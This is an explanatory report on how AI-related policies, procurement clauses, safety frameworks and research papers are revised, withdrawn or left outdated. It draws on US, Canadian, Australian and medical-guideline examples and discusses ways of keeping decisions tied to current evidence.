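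Two agency documents from 2026 show that officials do update their references. The Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, signed on February 18, 2026, lists six references. Four are the department's own documents, and the other two are M-25-21 and NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024. The policy does not list the 2024 memoranda or Biden's order.

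The reference to NIST's profile is correct because NIST has not withdrawn the profile, although it was written in response to Biden's revoked order. The list also omits M-25-22 and M-26-04. Omitting M-25-22 is reasonable because Interior's policy covers how staff use AI, not how the department buys it. It is less clearly reasonable to omit M-26-04, because OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to create a way for staff to report outputs that violate the two principles. Interior may have done this in another document.

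The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is a letter to contracting officers on how to carry out M-26-04. It appeared on May 8, almost two months after OMB's deadline for updating purchasing policies. Its list of federal AI policies is current, but two small errors suggest how text passes from one document to the next:

- The letter dates Executive Order 14179 to January 31, 2025, when the Federal Register published it. Trump signed it on January 23. M-25-22 has the same wrong date, while M-25-21 has the right one.
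- The letter attributes a definition of AI based on "human-defined objectives" to a defense act for 2019. Congress actually put that wording into its AI act of 2020.

Neither error is likely to affect a purchase. The letter's expiry terms could matter more. M-26-04 lapses in December 2027, but the Department of Energy's letter "remains in effect until superseded or canceled". If nobody acts, officers will keep inserting a clause based on an expired memorandum, and the clause will remain in effect for several years in each new contract. The department could have avoided this by giving the letter the same expiry date.

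The letter also calls for AI systems to comply with "NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidance", without naming an edition. This causes no confusion as long as version 1.0 is the only one. After NIST publishes a revision, suppliers and officers may disagree about which edition the letter means.

### GSA's AI clause

GSA spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause for contracts involving language models. An early draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), cited OMB memorandum M-25-22 by number in its definition of American AI systems. The citation would have done little harm if OMB had later replaced the memorandum, because the draft also defined these systems in full as AI systems "developed and produced in the United States".

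Citing M-24-18 by number alone would have been riskier. Under GSA's rules, a citation of a statute, executive order or OMB circular includes later amendments unless the text states otherwise. But the list doesn't include OMB memoranda, and OMB replaced M-24-18 with a differently numbered memorandum instead of amending it. A clause that relied on the old number would probably not cover the replacement.

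GSA published the final clause in the autumn, effective October 19. It issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets officials depart from a published regulation for a whole category of contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause stands until GSA rescinds it or adopts it through formal rulemaking. Until then, GSA staff must follow the deviation instead of the corresponding text in the Code of Federal Regulations, so a supplier who consults only the Code will find rules that those staff no longer use.

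Officers can add the clause to an existing contract, but GSA's rules call for "appropriate consideration", meaning the supplier should get something of value in return. Suppliers on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of companies with standing government contracts, have less choice. GSA updates these contracts together through a "mass modification". The law firm Bradley (2026) warned that suppliers would have 60 days to accept the AI clause or risk losing their contracts. Bradley expected the clause in the catalog's 32nd update, but according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA later planned it for the 34th, scheduled for November 6.

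Amending contracts individually lets each supplier negotiate but can leave thousands of contracts with old terms. A mass modification removes old terms quickly but puts most of the cost on suppliers. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA to phase the clause in and reduce the cost of compliance.

A company that sells the same model to GSA and the Department of Energy now has to follow two different clauses.

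| | Department of Energy, April 2026 | GSA, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | The supplier must ensure that default answers don't favor a party or ideology | Mostly removed after public comments; the government may test for ideological content |
| Accuracy | Processes that promote factual answers, and correction of repeated errors at no extra charge | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
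| Changes to the model | Written notice in advance if a change is likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety | Notice within seven days if a change materially increases bias or weakens safety or performance |

GSA revised its wording in response to two rounds of comments. The Energy Department's clause keeps its April wording until the department issues a new clause. Even then, contracts with the April text would keep it until someone amended them.

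The Energy Department's clause also requires suppliers to check every year that their systems still comply with "the principles of this clause". Each check provides new evidence about the system, but the standard is still the text of April 2026. If better ways of testing for bias appear in 2028, a supplier could pass without using them.

### California's guidelines

In September 2023, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop guidelines for buying and using generative AI, with the AI RMF, a federal framework that the state doesn't control, as their basis. Baker McKenzie's *The growing importance of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2024) reports that the published guidelines draw heavily on the framework's concepts and principles.

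Newsom directed officials to use the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which no longer represents the White House's position. California can keep applying the Blueprint's principles under its own authority. The main federal source for Newsom's order, the AI RMF, is still in its first version. The order could not have relied on Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed almost two months later.

When NIST revises the AI RMF, the California guidelines won't change automatically, because state officials wrote the framework's ideas into their own text. That protects the state from federal changes it dislikes, as with the compute threshold in SB 53. But a buyer in California has to check the state guidelines and the federal framework separately for revisions.

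Baker McKenzie's article could mislead a buyer who found it during market research today. It describes SB 1047 as awaiting Newsom's decision, but he vetoed the bill. It also describes a coming Colorado law that would give companies a legal defense if they follow the AI RMF, but Colorado has since replaced that act. The 2025 copyright notice below the article makes it look newer than it is.

### Australia's renumbered standard

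Australia replaced its AI guidance in a way that could change the meaning of a contract. Its Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 contained ten "guardrails" and advice on applying them when buying AI from suppliers. In October 2025 the government replaced it with Guidance for AI Adoption, which is also voluntary but has six practices instead.

| Subject | 2024 standard | 2025 guidance |
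|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | Guardrail 4 | Practice 5 |
| Human control | Guardrail 5 | Practice 6 |
| Record keeping | Guardrail 9 | No practice of its own |

Suppose a contract from early 2025 requires a supplier to meet "item 5 of the current Australian guidance on AI safety". Under a literal reading, the supplier's duty would have changed from human control to testing in October. A supplier that had agreed to follow "guardrail 9" might argue that its duty to keep records had ended. A court might well reject both readings, but the buyer could have prevented the dispute by describing the duty in words, such as "a named employee must be able to stop the system at any time".

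### Contract clauses that deal with change

Like legislators, government buyers can choose between a fixed edition of the guidance and the latest one. Buyers can also put a price on that choice and revisit it when a contract comes up for renewal.

| Clause | Cost to the buyer | Cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Edition at signing | Has to live with old guidance or pay for an amendment | Little at first, but it may have to follow different editions for different customers |
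| Edition in force | A higher price from the start, whether or not the guidance changes | Has to pay for changes it can't predict |
| Renegotiation at renewal | Old guidance until then, and a weak position if switching suppliers is expensive | Uncertainty about future terms, and the risk of losing the contract |

Suppose a supplier signs a three-year contract that requires it to follow the AI RMF. Both sides think NIST has a 50% chance of publishing a revision during that time, and they expect that adapting to it would cost the supplier $200,000.

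If the contract names version 1.0, the supplier has no reason to charge extra. If NIST then publishes the revision, the buyer can pay about $200,000 to switch to it or keep the old version. If the contract instead requires whichever version is current, the supplier will want at least $100,000 more at the start, half the cost of switching later, and probably something on top for taking the risk. The buyer pays this extra amount even if NIST never publishes the revision.

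The average cost is similar, so the better choice depends on who can absorb an unexpected cost. A large AI developer with hundreds of customers can spread the cost of adapting to a revision. A small company with one government contract might not survive a revision that cost $600,000 instead of $200,000. Small companies may therefore decide not to bid, which would leave the buyer with fewer suppliers.

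Renegotiating at renewal avoids guessing, but by then the agency's staff may depend on the product. If moving to a competitor would cost $500,000, the supplier could ask for well over $200,000 to adopt the new edition. To limit this problem, M-25-22 requires contract terms that make switching easier, such as the right to move data and models to another supplier.

A contract can also combine these approaches. It could name version 1.0, require the supplier to report any revision within 30 days, and let the buyer adopt the new edition after six months at a price based on the supplier's documented costs. The buyer could then accept a technical correction and decline a change it considered political. This takes more work than the other clauses because someone at the agency has to read each revision and decide whether to adopt it. For a $50,000 chatbot, naming the edition and checking again at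 renewal is probably enough.

GSA's clause limits another cost of change, that of taking a system out of service. If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failure, the supplier may have to pay this cost, but only up to 25% of the value of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. Without this limit, suppliers would have to set prices that allow for a much larger possible loss.

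Buyers also need to plan for publishers withdrawing guidance without replacing it, as the EEOC did with its documents on AI in hiring. A clause that requires "the edition in force" would then refer to nothing, and the supplier could argue that it no longer had any duty. Adding a sentence that says the last published edition applies until the parties agree on another would resolve this.

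## How do readers find out that a document has been changed or withdrawn?

A contract can require a supplier to report every revision of the guidance it follows, but someone still has to notice each one. How hard that is depends mostly on the publisher. Some publishers put a dated notice on the old document and link it to its successor. Others delete the page, as the EEOC did with its AI guidance, and readers have to guess what happened to the document.

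A notice on a web page helps only people who visit that page. Many readers open a PDF they saved a year ago or rely on software that gathers references. A policy writer therefore needs to know whether the document's old web address still works, whether saved copies include the notice, and whether software can read the document's status.

### Government guidance

NIST puts a document's status in its name. In October 2026 it published Witte's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2026), a draft revision of its advice on managing technology risks across a whole organization. The page's heading includes "Rev. 1 (Initial Public Draft)", and both the web address and the DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code for finding a publication online) end in "ipd". The page's hidden metadata include the word "Draft" in the report number, so a program that collects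 references can distinguish the draft from a final text. A draft doesn't replace the edition before it, so the earlier edition is the one to cite for NIST's settled advice until the final revision appears.

When NIST withdraws a publication in this series, it keeps the old page online and adds a cover sheet to the PDF giving the withdrawal date and any successor. Anyone who downloads the file after that date gets the notice, but copies saved earlier don't have it.

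GOV.UK, the British government's shared website, keeps withdrawn guidance at its original address under a banner that gives the withdrawal date and usually a reason. Departments also add dated notes about significant changes, but they can make edits they consider minor without adding a note. The site publishes the withdrawal date and explanation as structured data, so a program can check them without interpreting the banner. However, a lot of official guidance is a PDF attached to a page, and the banner is on the page. A reader who reaches the PDF through a search engine or an old link may see no warning.

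American agencies run their own websites, and their practices vary. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed the problem in a 2022 recommendation, *Public Availability of Inoperative Agency Guidance Documents*, which followed a November 2021 study by Todd Rubin. "Inoperative" guidance includes documents that an agency has rescinded, that later laws or court rulings have overtaken, or that have fallen into disuse.

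Federal law already required some openness. ACUS lists three statutes:

- The Federal Records Act requires agencies to post material of general public interest on their websites.
- The Freedom of Information Act calls for a notice in the Federal Register when an agency rescinds certain guidance addressed to the public.
- The E-Government Act sometimes requires the agency to put that notice on its website too.

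A 2007 OMB bulletin requires most agencies to list the significant guidance they have revised or withdrawn in the past year. They don't have to list older changes, so someone who checks the list fourteen months after a withdrawal may find no mention of it.

ACUS suggests several ways to label an old document, including a watermark on every page, a dated stamp at the top, and links between the old text and its successor. It also advises agencies to announce a withdrawal the same way they announced the original, so an agency that launched guidance with a press release should announce its withdrawal with one. It suggests keeping some old documents online, including those that people relied on and those that agencies often cited in contracts, permits or briefs. People may still need the exact wording, because an old contract can depend on text that the agency no longer uses.

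ACUS's recommendation isn't binding and leaves agencies plenty of choice. An agency could follow the advice on labels by writing "rescinded" in a table of links and leaving the documents unmarked, so a reader who reached one through a search engine would never see the label. A watermark works better because it stays on every later copy. ACUS doesn't ask for labels that software can read, although software could probably use a consistent table. The recommendation covers only documents that became inoperative after ACUS adopted it, unless an agency chooses to go further back.

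### Preprints

arXiv, a server where researchers post papers in fields such as physics, mathematics and computer science, treats every public version of a paper as permanent. Under the rules in *Submission Version Availability*, an author who replaces or withdraws a paper creates a new numbered version, and the paper's ordinary address always leads to the newest one. A writer can cite an exact version by adding its number. Readers who follow that link see the text the writer used, but they then depend on a banner to learn that a later version withdrew it.

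arXiv explains in *Withdrawing an article* that the withdrawn version displays a public reason and offers no download. The earlier full text remains available on its own page, under the banner. arXiv's rules don't provide for any mark on the PDF itself. Someone can therefore download a withdrawn paper today and send colleagues a file with no sign of its status.

bioRxiv, a similar server for biology, does more to prevent this. According to bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), it adds a "Withdrawn" watermark to the PDFs of all earlier versions. Since August 2023 it has also put "Withdrawn:" at the start of the title in the paper's metadata, so that the word appears in outside search engines and indexes. This is a simple fix for software that copies titles without checking anything else.

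Readers also need to know why a paper was withdrawn, because many withdrawn preprints contain no known error. When authors merge two papers on arXiv, for example, they withdraw one with a note that points to the combined version. Information about withdrawals is public but hard to collect in bulk, so Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) worked with arXiv to assemble a dataset of more than 14,000 withdrawn papers.

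Authors explain their withdrawals in free text, and one comment was just the code "60F15". Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the comments into ten categories and checked 1,620 of them by hand. About 40% of the withdrawals were for critical errors. Another 2,843 comments were about papers that had become part of another publication. GPT-4 was almost perfect at identifying withdrawals for errors, but much less reliable at identifying papers withdrawn because the results weren't new.

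A withdrawal may not be final. One paper was withdrawn at its third version and again at its fifth, so it must have been restored in between. A program that searched for any withdrawn version would have wrongly treated the fourth as withdrawn.

Finding out what replaced a withdrawn paper is even harder for software. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) searched arXiv's public interface for withdrawn mathematics papers and got about 2,600 results. It then used 23 text patterns to find papers whose authors had learned that someone else had already proved the result. Of the 26 usable cases, only 12 named the earlier work. Most of those gave an author and publication instead of an arXiv identifier, so a simple program could not find the earlier paper, although a person usually could.

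### Journals and retraction databases

Journals normally leave a retracted article at its old address, label it, and publish a separate retraction notice. Publishers can also send the retraction to Crossref, an organization that registers DOIs, and other software can get it from there. But Schneider, Woods and colleagues found in *Recommendations from the Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* (2021) that publishers and indexes had left many retracted papers unmarked, and that many of the PDFs had no watermark.

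The Retraction Watch database fills some of these gaps because its staff look for retractions themselves. Each entry includes the paper's DOI, publication date, retraction date and the reason for the retraction. According to Schneider and colleagues, one company that checked manuscripts' references was about to lose access to the data in 2021 because of licensing restrictions. Crossref acquired the database in September 2023 and made it freely available.

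DOIs make it possible to check far more citations than anyone could by opening each paper. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) checked nearly 1.6 million papers cited in Wikipedia articles against a database of retracted papers and found 538 that had been retracted. Government guidance usually has no DOI, and no comparable database appears to exist for it.

Readers can also learn of a retraction after they have saved a copy of the paper. Zotero, a program for storing references, warns users when a paper in their library has been retracted. Some journals put a "Check for updates" button in their PDFs that opens a page with the paper's current status. The button still works years later, but readers have to remember to click it.

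None of these tools corrects a summary that someone else has written. Schneider and colleagues describe a fraudulent trial of two blood pressure drugs, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2009. A society for family doctors had published a one-page summary of the trial in 2003. The summary was still prominent in search results in 2021, and its page did not mention the retraction.

| Publisher | Does the old address work? | Does a saved copy carry the notice? | Can software read the status? |
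|---|---|---|---|
| NIST technical series | Yes | Only if the reader downloads it after the withdrawal | Yes for drafts, from the page's metadata |
| GOV.UK | Yes | The web page does if saved after the withdrawal, but an attached PDF may not | Yes |
| US agencies that follow ACUS | Only if the agency keeps the document online | Yes, if the agency stamps or watermarks it | Depends on the agency |
| arXiv | Yes, and it leads to the withdrawal notice | No | Partly, because the reason is free text |
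| bioRxiv | Yes | Only if the reader downloads it after the withdrawal | Yes, from the title |
| Journals | Usually | Sometimes, through a watermark or an update button | Yes, if the retraction reaches Crossref or Retraction Watch |

### The MIT preprint

arXiv's system normally depends on authors to withdraw their own papers, which is a problem when an author refuses. Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, reported that a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists. Those who used it supposedly discovered 44% more materials, and patent filings rose by 39%. This is the student paper that MIT disowned in May 2025. By then it was well known in discussions of AI and science.

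MIT began a confidential review in early February 2025, after the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor raised concerns. On May 16, it announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data. It did not explain what was wrong, citing student privacy laws and its own policy.

MIT had told the author to withdraw the preprint, but he had not done so. MIT believed that only authors could submit withdrawal requests, so it asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn and suggested that keeping it online might violate arXiv's code of conduct.

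arXiv did have the power to act without an author. The dataset that Rao and colleagues assembled includes papers that arXiv's administrators had removed themselves, one for copying from Wikipedia and another for a personal attack. arXiv marked the MIT preprint as withdrawn before the end of May. Under its rules the original version stayed online, so people could still read the full text.

In January 2026, the economics index IDEAS still displayed the abstract of Toner-Rodgers's withdrawn preprint, with all its findings and no warning, and listed the paper as "revised May 2025". arXiv records a withdrawal as a new version, and IDEAS had apparently treated it as an ordinary revision. A policy writer who found the paper there could have thought that the author had recently improved it.

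By the time MIT made its statement, the preprint had also reached Congress. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members and committees, had published *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) on March 27. The briefing summarized three studies, including the MIT preprint. It repeated the 44% figure and reported that the most productive scientists had benefited most.

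The Congressional Research Service corrected the briefing quickly. The new version is dated May 16, the day of MIT's statement, although the file's timestamp is May 20. The briefing's author removed the preprint and added a closing note that names it and quotes MIT's advice not to rely on it. The footer changed from "Version 1" to "Version 2".

She also rewrote the conclusion. In the March version, two studies found that AI helped less experienced workers more, and a third found that it helped the strongest performers more. The May version includes only the finding about less experienced workers. Anyone who had used the briefing to argue that AI's effects on workers were mixed would have lost their only example of the strongest performers gaining more. The closing note leaves out this change, so a reader would have to compare the two versions to find it.

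That comparison is possible because EveryCRSReport, an independent archive, has kept both versions of the briefing. Its main page for the briefing shows the Congressional Research Service's corrected text, but the March PDF is still available at its own address without a warning. Keeping the old version helps historians, but someone who reaches it from a search engine may not realize it has been corrected, since "Version 1" in a footer doesn't show that a second version exists.

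The European Central Bank also referred to the preprint in a text dated April 1, 2025. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists this text and the congressional briefing, both of which appeared before MIT's statement. It lists no policy document that cited the preprint after May 2025. But it is a short selection of links, and a search of a large index of policy documents might find later citations.

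The Congressional Research Service could not have avoided its mistake by checking the paper's status. MIT had been reviewing the preprint for about seven weeks when the briefing appeared, but the review was confidential. Journals sometimes publish an "expression of concern" to warn readers about a paper while an investigation continues. A similar notice on arXiv in February would have warned both institutions, but it would also have cast doubt on a student's work before anyone had reached a conclusion, so MIT had a reason to wait.

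### Versions of company safety policies

AI companies publish and revise their safety policies themselves, and no outside publisher keeps the record. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy on severe risks from their models, and each company numbers its versions differently.

| Policy | Versions up to February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (September 2023), 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 (March 2025), 2.2 (May 2025), 3.0 (February 2026) |
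| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "Beta" (December 2023), Version 2 (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025) |

All three companies have explained major revisions in blog posts. Anthropic also keeps its earlier versions online with a list of changes, which makes its policy the easiest of the three to trace.

The size of a version number is a poor guide to the importance of a change. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy looks like a small update, but it narrowed the security standard for the company's more dangerous models so that the standard no longer had to cover theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic made this change about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anyone who read the policy's list of changes would have known about it.

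OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked how well its models could persuade people to change their beliefs. Version 2 dropped that category, and five months later Google DeepMind added a similar risk, harmful manipulation, to its own framework. If a 2024 government paper cited OpenAI's framework to show that developers monitor their models for dangerous persuasion, that citation would no longer support the claim, but Google DeepMind's framework would.

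Anthropic made a larger change in version 3.0, in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. It had already said it might lower the required safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would do little good if less careful developers carried on.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024, contain a similar promise. Anthropic and 15 other companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. An official who quotes this document as a description of Anthropic's current policy would be relying on a commitment that the company has since weakened. Anthropic could reply that it still meets the 2024 commitment, because the companies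 set the thresholds themselves. A careful writer would cite both the 2024 document and Anthropic's current policy, and point out the tension between them.

A withdrawal banner would not help that official, because the British government uses banners to mark its own decisions, and a company's change of policy doesn't withdraw a government document. Anthropic's list of changes would help only if the official already suspected that the policy had changed.

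### California's duty to publish changes

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days, along with their reasons for it. Those reasons can help readers tell a technical correction from a commercial or political decision.

A developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Officials could examine the removed passages later, even though the public can't.

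The law doesn't define "material", so developers are the first to judge which changes to a policy count. It also doesn't require them to number versions, mark the differences or keep the old text online. A developer could comply by replacing one PDF with another at the same address and adding a paragraph of reasons. Anyone who wanted to see exactly what had changed would need a saved copy of the earlier file.

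The 30-day period can also lead a careful reader to cite a superseded policy. If a developer changed its framework on March 1 and published the new text on March 31, a researcher who checked the website on March 20 would have had no way of knowing that the version posted there was out of date.

California's 30-day notice requirement applies only to the framework a developer publishes under SB 53, which may not be its best-known policy. Anthropic wrote a separate document for this purpose, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It can therefore change the voluntary policy without giving this notice, unless the change also alters the compliance framework. A policy writer relying on one of Anthropic's commitments has to check which of the two documents contains it.

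## What keeps decisions tied to current evidence?

When a publisher changes its guidance, documents that cite the old text stay the same until someone notices the change, decides whether it matters and rewrites whatever depends on it. Publishers can review guidance on fixed dates or after certain events, or update one recommendation at a time. Experts can publish regular summaries of new evidence, and software can check references against lists of withdrawn documents. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from medicine.

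### How quickly does guidance go out of date?

*Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* summarizes a study by Shekelle and colleagues of 17 American clinical guidelines. They estimated that at least one in ten was out of date within 3.6 years and about half within 5.8 years. They recommended reassessing guidelines every three years, the low end of their estimate for when one in ten would be out of date.

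*Updated recommendations* examined nine updated guidelines from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and found a median of 7.2 years between versions. Another analysis put the median useful life of a NICE guideline at five years. The two samples differ, so the gap between these figures is only a rough estimate of the delay, but it suggests that some guidelines stay in use for years after they need revision.

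### Scheduled review in Canada

Canada's federal government set a much faster review schedule for its rules on automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) provided for a review every six months after April 1, 2019. It tells departments how to use AI and other software in decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit or a visa. The directive is binding, so it is more than guidance, but it is a good test of a review clause.

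| Schedule | Reviews due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months from April 2019 | Eight by April 2023 | Three |
| Every two years from April 2023 | One by April 2025 | One, apparently about two months late |

The first review may have started on time. Officials took more than 18 months to finalize its amendments, which appeared in spring 2021, so they had probably begun work by autumn 2019. The third review should have been under way by the time they finished the first.

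Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked on the team responsible for the directive, explained in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* why the schedule had failed. Departments had published only five of the impact assessments the directive required, so the team had little evidence about how the rules worked. Frequent changes also made the rules less predictable. Approval was so slow that amendments could be outdated when they appeared. The team was almost always in "review mode", which left less time to help departments follow the existing rules.

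The Government of Canada accepted a proposal to lengthen the interval between reviews of the directive. Its *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the interval to two years and let the government's chief information officer request extra reviews. Officials began the fourth review in summer 2024 and planned to publish the result in late spring 2025. IAB Canada, an advertising trade association, reported the updated directive in its *Policy Summer Reading List* at the start of summer.

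Faster approval would do more than extra reviews to shorten the time outdated rules stay in force. Suppose a requirement becomes outdated at a random point in the review cycle and officials need 18 months to replace it. With a two-year cycle, the next review is a year away on average, so the old text stays in force for another 30 months. A six-month cycle would cut the average wait for a review to three months, but the old text would still stay in force for 21 months.

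Reviewers can also miss outdated text. The 2021 and 2023 versions of Canada's directive both defined AI as technology for tasks that would ordinarily require "biological brainpower". Officials proposed replacing this with the OECD's newer definition only in the fourth review. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), they also proposed deleting a duty to release source code because the government had rescinded the earlier requirements behind it. The secretariat dates the archived version of those requirements to March 2020, so the duty had apparently stayed in the directive for more than four years after they ended.

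### Expiry dates

Canada's directive stays in force when a review is late, but a document with an expiry date lapses unless officials renew it. An expiry date puts more pressure on officials than a review date does, though they can still renew a document without reading it closely. They can also miss the deadline and lose a rule that people need.

There appears to be no good evidence on whether expiry dates keep AI guidance more current. They probably work best for temporary advice, such as a stopgap for banks that use generative AI. A milder version for safety rules would leave the text in force but end a privilege attached to it. For example, a state could stop accepting a framework as a safe harbor if no official had reviewed it for three years. Companies would need advance warning, since an official's delay could end their legal protection.

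### Reviews triggered by events

A publisher can also decide in advance which events will lead to a review. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) lists events that could prompt NICE to update a guideline, and most of them have a plausible equivalent in AI.

| Event in medicine | Possible equivalent for AI guidance |
|---|---|
| A study that could change a recommendation | A test of current models that contradicts the guidance |
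| A major change in policy or legislation | A government revokes an order or replaces a framework |
| Withdrawal of a drug, or a serious safety warning | Researchers find that a recommended safety test is faulty |
| Data showing that a disease has become more or less severe | Incident reports showing a new kind of failure |

The hard part is choosing how sensitive the trigger for a review should be. If every new leading model triggered one, OpenAI's releases alone would have caused at least three reviews between July and November 2026. A better trigger would be a result that undermines a particular piece of advice. If the advice depends on novices being unable to complete a certain laboratory task with AI, a trial in which they complete it should trigger a review, whichever model they used.

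Canada applies this method to individual AI systems as well as to its rules. A department must update its impact assessment when a system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of changes that require an update, such as better analytical abilities or a different group of clients. Routine maintenance and security patches don't require one, and neither does retraining a model if its abilities stay much the same.

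Suppose an immigration office uses a language model to summarize visa applications for its officers. A security patch would not require a new assessment, but replacing the model with a more capable one probably would. The office can't reassess the model in time unless it knows about the change, so its contract has to require the supplier to report changes.

Triggers also miss gradual change. A test may become a little less useful with each new model, even if no single result clearly discredits it. A scheduled review can catch this, which is a good reason to use both methods.

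### Living guidelines

The publisher of a living guideline updates recommendations individually as new evidence arrives. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* illustrates the problem this avoids with a heart failure guideline containing 37 recommendations. If five are out of date, it isn't obvious whether the publisher should rewrite the whole document. If the guideline is a living one, the publisher can replace those five and keep the other 32.

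NICE kept 26 COVID-19 guidelines up to date by searching for new research every week and checking on ongoing trials every month. It could also call on a standing panel of experts. On average, it published an update 29 days after deciding one was necessary. McFarlane and colleagues, who work at NICE, measured how long the recommendations lasted.

| Type of recommendation | Number | Median life |
|---|---|---|
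| All types | 1,182 | 739 days |
| How to organize services | 620 | 739 days |
| Diagnosis | 146 | 368 days |
| Treatment with drugs | 205 | 335 days |
| Treatment without drugs | 80 | 775 days |

Even during a pandemic, half of the recommendations lasted about two years. The advice on drugs changed much faster, so reviewing every recommendation equally often would have wasted effort on some and neglected others. The figures are rough because they count withdrawals as well as changes based on new evidence, and they cover only the 30 months to August 2022.

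A recommendation that lasts a long time is also not necessarily right. Those based on quantitative research lasted a median of 321 days, compared with 739 days for those based on the committee's consensus. This is probably because researchers were still running trials on some questions, while on others nobody produced evidence that could have changed the committee's mind. Old AI guidance may similarly remain in use because nobody has tested it.

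Keeping guidance current takes considerable work. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* describes a full search for about four to five years of new evidence on each of four Spanish guidelines. The search found 39,136 references. In a sample of 113 of the guidelines' 249 recommendations, 69 references proved important and 25 recommendations (22%) potentially needed an update. If the other recommendations were similar, the researchers had to sift through roughly 260 references to find each important one.

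Some guideline groups can't afford to update their advice continuously. *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension* says a living approach would be ideal for advice on high blood pressure in pregnancy. The guideline group expected some recommendations to need updating within two years, but it lacked steady funding for software and specialist staff.

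Publishers can reduce the work by searching for new evidence less often. *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?* surveyed people about topics in Australia's living stroke guidelines. Respondents considered monthly searches necessary for only 6% of the topics assessed and more often preferred a search every six months or every year. Expected workload probably influenced their answers. *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?*, an evaluation of the same guidelines, found that developers and users considered the approach feasible and acceptable, and it found signs of greater trust in the guidelines. These results are encouraging but don't show that patients received better care.

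### What would carry over to AI?

AI guidance could be structured like a living guideline, with a separate date, evidence and history for each recommendation. NIST, for example, could then replace advice on one kind of test without reissuing a whole framework. A standing panel would also save the time spent recruiting experts for each revision.

Publishers of AI guidance could choose which recommendations to keep continually updated in much the same way as Australia's COVID-19 taskforce, which searched for evidence every day. According to *The National COVID‐19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce*, the taskforce's panels considered how much a question affected patients, how many people it concerned, how much current practice varied, how uncertain the evidence was and how likely new evidence was to appear. Advice on testing AI for biological risks would rank high on most of these measures. Advice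 to name a person responsible for each AI system would rank low, because new models are unlikely to change it.

Medicine's methods for combining studies would transfer less well to AI. A drug trial from 2021 and another from 2024 can test the same molecule, so researchers can pool their results for a more precise estimate. Two AI trials from those years would almost certainly test different models, and their average might not describe either model. A living AI guideline would therefore need to rerun important tests on newer models instead of just adding new studies to the old ones.

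AI researchers publish much of their work as preprints, and developers keep some of the most relevant results private. A weekly search of journals would miss both. Legal procedure can also delay updates. NICE can change a recommendation in a month because it is advice, but an agency often has to publish a proposal and consider comments before it can change a binding regulation.

### Regular evidence updates

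Experts can summarize new evidence without changing any guidance. The main example in AI is the International AI Safety Report, which a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes for governments. The group published the first full edition in January 2025, two shorter "key updates" that October and November, and a second full edition in February 2026.

The report covers AI's capabilities, its risks and the available safeguards but does not recommend particular policies, so the experts can update their account of the evidence without having to agree on new rules. An official who must make a decision before a framework is next revised can use the framework for procedure and the latest update for the facts.

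Updates don't correct earlier documents, though, so a policy paper that cites the January 2025 edition will still cite it after the experts have changed their view. Short updates also cover only some subjects, and readers may not know whether a subject was left out because nothing had changed or because nobody had checked it. The experts could solve this by listing their main findings in every update and marking each as changed, unchanged or not reviewed. Nobody appears to have measured whether governments revise their policies after an update.

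### Do alerts about retracted papers work?

The largest test of citation alerts had a disappointing result. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre describe a randomized trial of RetractoBot, a program that emails researchers who have cited a retracted paper. They assigned 7,958 retracted papers to the alert group and 7,963 to a control group. In January and February 2024, the program sent 246,749 emails about the papers in the alert group.

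DeVito and colleagues then counted new citations for a year, starting in May 2024. The alerts made no significant difference to the citation rate (estimated change −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041).

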